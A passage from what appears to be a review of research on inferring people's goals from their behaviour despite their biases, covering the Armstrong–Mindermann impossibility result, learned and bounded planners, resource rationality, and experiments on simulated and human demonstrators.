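Any reward function R is compatible with π, because a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π. The machine therefore cannot rule out any R without some information about her planner.

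Potential shaping also leaves rewards ambiguous, but a machine with the right model of a person can remove most of that ambiguity by watching them in several environments. More environments don't help when the machine has to learn biases and goals together, because the person's policy π already specifies what they do in every environment.

The ambiguity can also lead a machine to choose badly. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than the best choice would have given. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Suppose it must choose between two actions for a person, each worth anything from −1 to 1. If it picks one, that action may be worth −1 and the other 1, for a regret of 2. The best it can do is toss a coin, which limits the expected regret to 1, half of the worst possible.

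### Three bad explanations

The woman who joined a gym to get fit but went home when she reached the door shows what can go wrong. The table gives four explanations of her behaviour and what a machine would do for her based on each one.

| Planner | Reward function | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Paying and exercising are bad, and being fit is good enough to outweigh them | Help her to exercise |
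| Indifferent: does the same whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | Sign her up and send her home |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | Stop her from joining |

All four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate, and explanations like these can be built for any policy. Under the indifferent explanation she wants nothing, under the greedy one she never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy one every choice she makes is a mistake.

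### Does simplicity help?

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. One might hope that it would also exclude the degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any explanation that fits her behaviour into a program for her policy. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Conversely, adding only a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a degenerate explanation. For the greedy one, those lines give a reward of 1 to an action that matches the policy and 0 to any other, then pick the action with the highest reward.

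Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long, and each of these conversions adds at most 100 bits. Then every explanation that fits is at least 999,900 bits long. The degenerate ones are at most 1,000,100 bits long, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest explanation.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are all short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the argument so far is a proof for any language in which the conversions are short.

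This doesn't yet show that the degenerate explanations are more probable than the sensible one. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the sensible explanation took 999,950 bits, it could still be far more probable than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of every mistake, which the policy leaves open. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to include how far each price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

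These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but so is her policy. If her brain produces behaviour by pursuing goals with a limited planner, the shortest program for the policy may have the same structure, and the sensible explanation would then add little complexity. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought the conclusion was probably right but wanted more rigorous support for this step. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the reply, and regarded the result on simplicity as its main contribution because Everitt and colleagues had already proved something very close to the rest.

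Another result, which does not depend on the conjecture, is that reversing the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged if the planner reverses the signs again before using them. Under the reversed explanation, the woman enjoys paying and sweating, dreads being fit, and plans against her own wishes. A machine that accepted it would sign her up and keep her out of the gym. The reversal adds at most a few symbols to the program, and possibly none, since it may only require replacing "max" with "min", which is the same length. A preference for short programs is therefore a very weak reason to believe that she wants to be fit rather than the opposite.

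Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. The indifferent planner ignores the rewards and runs the policy, so it is about as fast as the policy.

### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise. Here the facts are the woman's behaviour, and her reward function determines what a machine ought to do for her. They call the missing premise a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational. A machine cannot learn this premise by observing behaviour.

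Their poker example suggests that part of the difficulty is more ordinary than this. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but she calls either way. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Her goal would then be a fact about her that her action doesn't reveal. Reading a human brain this way would require knowing what its parts represent, which is itself a hard problem.

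Even a complete reading of her brain at the gym door could reveal that she wishes to be fit and wishes to go home, and how strong each wish is, but still leave open which one a machine should serve. Hume's argument applies more directly here, because the question is which of her own tendencies to count as a mistake.

One objection is that people make such judgements all the time and often agree. Most of us would say that the woman's willpower failed at the door, not that she collects gym cards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies as evidence that people have little trouble allowing for one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree. But their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so they conclude that people who agree must share normative assumptions.

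I think that is right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether the shared assumptions are good ones.

Liu and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how rational others are, so observers can agree and all be wrong. Observers also disagree with each other. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it was rational to do in the Allais paradox, a puzzle closely related to the choices between £30 and £40. Their participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing the argument for the other side.

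*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that machines learn directly from people's normative judgements, guided by theories of how people reason about norms. Expected utility theory is little help with this because it doesn't explain how someone might reason about which basic preferences to have.

### Which assumptions are reasonable?

Often the most direct evidence of a mistake is that the person admits it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the student says "I thought I had plenty of time", most people would conclude that the student misjudged the time rather than that they like working late. But speaking is also behaviour, so a degenerate planner can produce the same words. The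 machine has to assume that such reports are usually sincere and accurate, which is plausible for a missed deadline but less so for biases that people don't notice in themselves. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

A machine could instead assume that people's choices are close to optimal. This assumption rules out the anti-greedy planner and the woman who plans against her own wishes. It works best for tasks people find easy, such as walking to a café, and worst for tasks where they most need help.

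Another approach is to use tasks whose goal is already known, such as the delivery game that Knox and colleagues taught people to play. The machine can then learn how people fall short of the goal and allow for the same errors in other tasks. The experimenter still has to assume that participants wanted to win and weren't just trying to finish early.

Knowing people's goals in some tasks helps a machine infer their goals in others only if people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for variations on one task but strong across different tasks, because people may have special habits for each. Consistent planning is not enough without another assumption, since someone who always plans against her own wishes is also consistent.

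### A neural network as the planner

Shah and colleagues tested two combinations of these assumptions. Both included the assumption that the demonstrator plans the same way across tasks. One added the assumption that the rewards for some of the tasks are known, and the other added the assumption that the demonstrator plans nearly optimally.

The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties and moves sometimes went in an unintended direction. The six kinds of simulated demonstrator included an optimal one, a short-sighted one, and two that misjudged probabilities, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other two discounted hyperbolically. The naive one didn't foresee that its preferences would change, while the sophisticated one planned around those changes. Each kind also had a noisy version that applied the softmax rule to its Q-values.

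The researchers used a value iteration network as the planner. Ordinary value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every square and repeatedly uses the Bellman equation to update each value from those of neighbouring squares. The network performs ten rounds of a similar update, but training can alter the update rule, so the network can learn a demonstrator's biases. The network is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the rewards would alter the predicted policy. The program can therefore start with any rewards and adjust them until the prediction matches what the demonstrator did.

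Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards behind another 1,000. Algorithm 2 is given none of the rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator.

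Shah and colleagues compared these with the same network trained to imitate either an optimal or a softmax planner, and with an exact planner that used a smoothed version of value iteration. Each score is the reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

| Planner used for inference | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
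|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assuming softmax choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat either fixed assumption on average. Algorithm 1 scored 9.8 points higher than the softmax assumption, and Algorithm 2 scored 6.7 points higher. But when the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner scored 98.1 and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9. This 11.2-point loss came from using a network that plans approximately, and Shah and colleagues concluded that it "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias.

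That wording is too strong for the paper's results. The exact planner did very well with noiseless demonstrators, even biased ones, perhaps because most of them still ended up at the best square, which revealed its location. With noisy demonstrators it did about as badly as the network that assumed optimal choice, and across all twelve demonstrators it scored 17.6 points less than Algorithm 1. Approximate planning therefore seriously hurt performance when demonstrators were noiseless, but a wrong assumption about noise hurt it much more.

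The experiment also showed that, as the impossibility theorem implies, a model can predict behaviour well without learning the demonstrator's goals. When Shah and colleagues left out Algorithm 2's initial training on an optimal planner, the network and rewards it learned predicted behaviour better. For the optimal demonstrator, they correctly predicted 72% of actions in grids with the walls moved, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. But the inferred rewards were almost useless, scoring 2.6 compared with 88.5 for the full algorithm.

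### Is approximate planning still the obstacle?

Networks that plan have improved a great deal since 2019. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original value iteration network solved well under 40% of 100 × 100 mazes, while their version solved nearly all of them. Their version lets the update rule depend on the map, so it can update walls and open squares differently, and it trains the intermediate layers directly as well as the last one. They trained it to follow shortest paths, so its success doesn't show how well it would learn a biased planner or recover rewards.

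Schwarzer and colleagues avoided the obstacle by leaving out the planner. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour. They reran Shah and colleagues' grid experiment with 5,000 training examples. The method scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and matched or beat Algorithm 1 each time. So when some rewards are known, approximate planning need no longer be an obstacle, at least in small grids.

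They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means being at the goal throughout, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored zero or less. The method could also learn from a demonstrator that reliably reached for the mirror image of its goal, because it could infer the pattern from the known rewards.

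This success depends on a lot of labelled data. In a harder test, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, the robot scored 0.78 at picking up and placing an object. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, it scored 0.02. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, but only if people behave the same way during training and use. This condition may not hold if, for example, the training data comes from a laboratory game played for money, because the same person may make different mistakes at home.

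The method also never separates a person's biases from her goals, so it cannot identify where she is going wrong. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed that the reward function was known and inferred which objects a driver tends to overlook. In a simple driving game with 1,000 simulated drivers, they accurately recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones or ice. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to measure, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers usually attended to them anyway. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate a simulated driver's biases. They leave inferring rewards and biases together, and testing the method on human drivers, to future work.

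## Do models of limited reasoning improve inference?

Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a driver's mistakes came from limited attention when they estimated which objects the driver overlooked. Other researchers have modeled limits on search, memory or knowledge. If a few such limits cause many of people's biases, a learner can estimate a handful of numbers instead of a whole planner. Models of limited reasoning often predict people's actions better than the softmax rule, but most of the evidence that they improve inferences about goals comes from simulated agents.

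### The cost of thinking

Resource rationality is the view that people make the best use of limited computation. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made the general case for it in 2020. On this view, as *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* defines it, the best heuristic h is the one with the best trade-off between the quality of the decision and the cost of reaching it:

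h* = the h that maximises E[utility of the decision h leads to] − E[cost of using h]

Suppose a traveller has checked route A and knows that it is worth a, a number between 0 and 10. Route B is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and finding out which takes effort worth 1. If she stops thinking now, she takes A. If she checks B, half the time she finds the better route and takes it, and half the time she falls back on A. Checking is therefore worth

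0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × a − 1

Checking brings her more than A on average only if A is worth less than 8. If A is worth 3, checking brings her 5.5 on average, so she should check. If A is worth 9, checking brings her 8.5 on average, so she should stop. Her best strategy is to settle for A if it is worth at least 8. This is satisficing, with an aspiration level that comes from the cost of effort. If checking costs 2, the level drops to 6.

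When there are more routes and more things to check, each check affects whether the next is worth making. Researchers describe this as a metalevel MDP. Its states are the person's beliefs, its actions are the possible computations and stopping, and its reward is the expected value of the final decision minus a penalty for each computation. Thinking usually helps less the longer it goes on, while the total penalty keeps growing. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the net benefit therefore rises to a peak and then falls.

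A softmax learner can misinterpret this traveller's choice. Suppose checking costs 2, A is worth 7 and B is in fact worth 10, and she takes A without checking. A softmax learner with β = 1 that assumes she knows both values gives this choice a probability of 4.7%, so it tends to infer that A has some hidden appeal for her. A learner given her cost of effort predicts the choice and infers only that A is worth at least 6 to her.

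The softmax rule is resource-rational if the cost of thinking is the information cost that Ortega and Braun used. *Inverse Decision Modeling*, by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), extends this idea with separate information costs for choosing actions, for knowledge of how the world works and for updating beliefs. The models below mostly replace the information cost with a more specific limit.

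### How far ahead people plan

Experimenters can't observe planning directly, but they can record which information people pay to see. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a task in which participants plan a route across a map where every location hides a gain or a loss. Participants pay a fee to click on a location and reveal its value, so each click stands for a step of planning. Frederick Callaway and colleagues used this method in 2022 to compare people's planning with the optimal strategy. People's clicks broadly followed that strategy and changed with the task in ways that no single heuristic predicted, but they also departed from it in regular ways that the model did not explain.

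People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) compared people's first plans with those of planners that searched one to eight steps ahead. At every level of problem difficulty, the best-fitting planner was usually the one that searched just far enough to find the solution. This suggests that people avoid planning further ahead than they need to, although they must then have some quick way of judging how far that is.

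Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a harder task in 2023, a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. Their model scores positions by simple features and searches ahead from the most promising moves. It predicted people's moves, response times and eye movements, and its estimates of planning depth rose with expertise, in the laboratory and among people playing on their phones. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* puts experienced players' search depth at about five moves and argues that people use much shallower simulation for games they have never played.

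*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that, outside the laboratory, chess players spend longer on moves where thinking brings a larger benefit, and take account of the downside of using up time.

Some limits on planning do not save enough effort to justify the worse choices they cause. In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues found that people stopped considering a sequence of moves once it included a large loss, even when a larger gain followed. They kept doing this when it was badly counterproductive. A learning algorithm that assumed people always plan as well as their resources allow would misinterpret these choices.

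### Can a cost function explain anything?

Critics object that resource rationality is too flexible. A researcher can make any strategy a person uses come out as optimal by assigning it no computational penalty and every other strategy a very large one. This construction resembles the degenerate planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem.

The theory still makes testable predictions if the costs stay fixed while something else changes. Suppose a quick way of answering a question is right 60% of the time and a careful way is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that someone answers carefully for a prize of €1 but quickly for a prize of €10. Being careful for €1 makes sense only if the extra effort costs her at most €0.20, and being quick for €10 makes sense only if it costs her at least €2. No fixed cost meets both conditions, so the theory would be wrong about her. The economists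 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved a general version of this test in 2015 for people who choose what information to acquire. Experimenters can also set the cost themselves, as with the fee for each click.

I find this reply convincing for experiments in which the researcher controls the rewards. It is weaker when a machine has to infer the rewards, because a person's choices show only how much the effort of thinking matters relative to the rewards. The same problem of scale arises with β.

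*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* gives a reason to doubt that people think optimally. If people can't compute the best action, they can hardly compute the best way to think. Defenders of resource rationality suggest that evolution found good strategies for them, but the paper proves that the problem evolution would have had to solve is also intractable. A learner doesn't need people to think optimally, though, since a rough model of their limits may still predict their mistakes.

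### Three early methods

In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a model that infers the preferences of people who may hold false beliefs or discount hyperbolically. In one example, a person walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A model that assumes near-optimal choice infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Theirs infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together, so it can infer that the person preferred the café but gave in to temptation. The researchers invented the scenarios and asked participants to explain the behaviour in them. The participants also appealed to systematic mistakes, so the study shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about others, but not that they are correct.

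In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled planners that stop searching early. Their simulated agent searches for a plan with a limited budget, carries out what it has found, then searches again, so it can set off in a useless direction and have to go back. The learner keeps a set of possible goals and partial plans and extends the plans only as it sees new actions, which saves a lot of computation. On simulated routes, including ones with failures and backtracking, the learner identified goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL with a softmax rule.

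In 2023, Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas treated the amount of computation itself as unknown. They assumed that people run a procedure whose answer improves at each step, and stop after b steps:

P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action after b steps)

The learner fits the distribution of the budget b to people's choices. Jacob et al. tested this on navigation, language and moves from human chess games, and the model predicted choices as well as or better than a softmax model. It also inferred larger budgets for stronger chess players. In this model, a weak player reliably misses whatever lies beyond a certain depth, whereas in a softmax model, the player makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

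### Tests on simulated agents

Banerjee and colleagues modelled limited attention as a choice of what to notice. Before setting off, a driver picks a set of objects C, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The value of noticing that set is

value(C) = expected reward from the resulting plan − number of objects in C

The probability of picking C is proportional to exp(value(C) + bias(C)), where the bias covers habits such as ignoring ice. Suppose a cone is in the way, the penalty for hitting it is 10, and driving around it adds no penalty. Noticing the cone is worth 9. With a bias of −10 against noticing cones, the driver notices it with odds of e⁻¹, or 27% of the time. If the obstacle is instead a parked car with a penalty of 100, noticing it is worth 99, and the same bias makes practically no difference. The biases in the simulation ranged from −50 to 50, so even a driver with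 the strongest bias would notice a car directly in their path.

To estimate the biases, the learner calculates how probable the driver's actions are for each set of objects the driver might have noticed. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the driver was to notice that set, and looks for the biases that make the average highest.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain the same behaviour. They generated 100 drives by an agent that tended to ignore ice, then fitted an IRL model with a softmax β, a rate of random actions, a discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. The original agent crossed two patches of ice about equally often. The fitted agent mostly crossed only the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach its destination. The researchers chose this scene to show that IRL can fail,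 and the reward had few adjustable parts, so a more flexible one could have fitted better. But it would have treated the agent's failure to account for ice as a liking for particular patches of it.

The test on recorded traffic used 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes. Each driver noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and the learner recovered three biases in which vehicle the drivers noticed. The model fixes at the start what the driver notices, whereas a person would usually look again when something new appeared.

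*More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), deals with people who act sensibly on faulty memories. In the paper's task, an agent must look at an object in a side room, then walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The agent plans as well as it can given this forgetting.

With θ = 0.4, the agent has a 22% chance of remembering a single look after three steps. With four looks in a row, the chance that it remembers at least one rises to 40%, so the trained agent lingers in the room. With θ = 0.7, it often forgets on the way and goes back to check. With θ = 1, it guesses without looking. A learner that assumes perfect memory would have to treat the lingering and the return trips as errors, or as signs that the agent likes the room.

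The learner uses a nested particle filter, which keeps a list of possible values of θ and, for each value, a list of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the combinations that made the move likely. The error in its estimate of θ fell by 90% by step 45 and averaged less than 0.01 after 100 steps. An assistant trained to use these estimates left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and gave directions to the most forgetful ones.

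These results come from favourable conditions. The learner already had the correct model of forgetting and the agent's goal, and θ could take only eleven values. Zhu and colleagues inferred only how forgetful the agent was, and they did not compare their method with a softmax learner in these experiments. The assistant does show a practical advantage of modelling a specific limit, because a low β would not show whether someone needs a reminder or an instruction.

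### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone trying restaurants in a new city can't yet choose based on how much she likes each one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what a machine can infer from such a person's choices, using proofs instead of experiments. It considers two assumptions about how she learns.

In one, her average shortfall from the best option approaches zero over time. This is called no-regret learning, and it covers many ways to learn. The machine can infer what she likes best but not how much she likes anything else, as with the perfect demonstrator who always went to the better café. But the machine need only repeat her last order to serve her well at the same restaurant. If dishes are worth between 0 and 1, its total loss will be at most 1 more than hers.

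In the other, she follows the softmax rule using her current estimates, which gradually become correct. The machine can then recover all the values from how often she picks each option:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log of a's share of choices − average of the logs) + constant

With β = 1 and true values of 2, 1 and 0, her long-run shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, from which the formula correctly recovers a gap of 1 between each value and the next. If she chooses at random for the first ten of 100 meals, the inferred gaps average 0.91 and 0.80. After 1,000 meals they average 0.99 and 0.98, so the early mistakes have little effect in the long run. The method works only if she keeps choosing noisily once her estimates are right.

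### A test on pedestrians and drivers

The most direct recent test on people, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), concerns planning depth. It used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. It started from adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training one program to distinguish people's actions from a policy's, while training the policy to earn that reward. The standard version assumes a softmax planner that considers the whole future.

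Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards to a different depth, meaning a different number of steps, and uses a rough learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network assigns a probability to each depth based on the situation. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what the person did in situations held back from training.

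| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, varying by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the depth accounts for most of the improvement in the crossing task, while letting it vary by situation matters more in the overtaking task. The models in the third and fourth rows have the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the difference between them. Lowering β in the finished standard model would not have closed the gap, because the most likely action would stay the same. However, the new model has one advantage unrelated to depth, which is that its final network learns directly from people's recorded actions, as in imitation learning, whereas the standard model learns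 from them only through the reward.

Plain imitation still predicted best. In the overtaking task, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched it at 79.4%. A designer who only wants to predict drivers on this road would not need a reward function.

The comparison of rewards matters more for inferring what people want. The new model's learned rewards had an average correlation with the standard model's of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly more closely. A better account of planning therefore improved the predictions a good deal but changed the inferred rewards little. The study can't show whether those small changes were improvements, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

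Kim and colleagues also found correlations between inferred depth and questionnaire scores, but these are weak evidence that inferred depth describes how a person thinks. More anxious people varied their depth less in the crossing task (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer significant after controlling for their game scores. In the overtaking task, impulsive people's depth changed more when a car was close ahead, but this measure of change was not very consistent between training runs.

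Large-scale data also support limited horizons. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Google Maps routes in which a model that planned ten steps ahead predicted people's routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot infers the purpose of a task from one to three demonstrations. It considers possible explanations written as short programs and scores each by how sensible the demonstration would be if the explanation were true, applying a softmax rule to both the plan and the movements. After one demonstration, its success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of a system that planned with a vision-language model alone. That system also lacked the robot's planner for checking explanations, so the gain doesn't isolate the value of modelling bounded rationality.

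### Habits without explanations

People often make the same mistake every day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a way to predict such mistakes without knowing their cause. Under the usual softmax rule, a person makes a fresh random choice each time. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, she draws a whole policy at random and sticks to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

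Here J(π) is the total reward she can expect from following policy π. Better policies are more likely, but whatever policy she has, her past actions are evidence about her future ones.

In their example, a woman can walk to work by route A, worth 4, route B, worth 5, or route C, worth 1. The machine is given these values. With β = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, so the softmax rule predicts B with a probability of 148.4/205.7, or 72%. She then takes A four days in a row. For the fifth day, the rule still predicts B with a probability of 72%, because it treats each day as independent.

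A policy in this example is a set of probabilities for the three routes. Before it has data on her walks, the new model weights each policy by the exponential of its average reward. After four days, it multiplies this weight by the probability that the policy would have produced A each time.

| Policy | Weight before | Chance of A four times | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 55 | 100% | 55 |
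| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 67 | 41% | 27 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 90 | 6% | 6 |
| Always B | 148 | 0% | 0 |

If only reward makes some mixtures of the three routes more likely than others at the start, averaging over all the mixtures gives A a probability of 35% on the first day. The probability rises to 52%, 62% and 68% over the next three days and reaches 73% on the fifth, the figure Laidlaw and Dragan report.

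They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together. There are far too many possible policies to list in a table, so they trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies with roughly the right probabilities. They trained another network to predict a player's next action from the player's earlier ones. In all three kitchens they tried, the softmax model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as an imitation program trained on other people's games, although its only human data came from the three-minute game it was predicting.

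The softmax model failed partly because of how often players waited. Most of their actions were "stay", which does nothing, and a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the softmax model improved, but the new model and imitation still outperformed it.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to cooperate with a simulated partner based on human play. Programs trained with partners simulated by the new model earned more than those trained with softmax partners. But giving a program a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come more from practising with a wide range of consistent partners than from adapting to a particular partner, though they suggest that programs with memory may be harder to train.

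The rewards were known in all of these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to later work. The route example shows how much the policy distribution could change that inference. Suppose C is known to be worth 1, but either A is worth 5 and B 4, or the reverse. Under the softmax rule, each trip by route A favours A being worth 5 by 2.7 to 1, so four trips favour it by 55 to 1. Under the policy distribution, with the same settings as before, four trips favour it by only 1.8 to 1. Even a thousand trips could not push the odds above 2.7 to 1, because a settled habit counts as a single choice under this model.

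This caution is right if she took A on her first day by chance and never reconsidered, but it wastes most of the evidence if she thinks about the route each morning.

The model also doesn't identify why she takes A. She may believe that B is closed, she may never have looked at a map, or she may just be used to A. A model of false beliefs, such as the one by Evans and his co-authors, predicts that she will switch when she learns that B is open, whereas the policy distribution doesn't represent her beliefs and would keep predicting A. A delivery robot that only has to stay out of her way just needs to predict her route, but an assistant deciding whether to tell her about B needs to know why she takes A.
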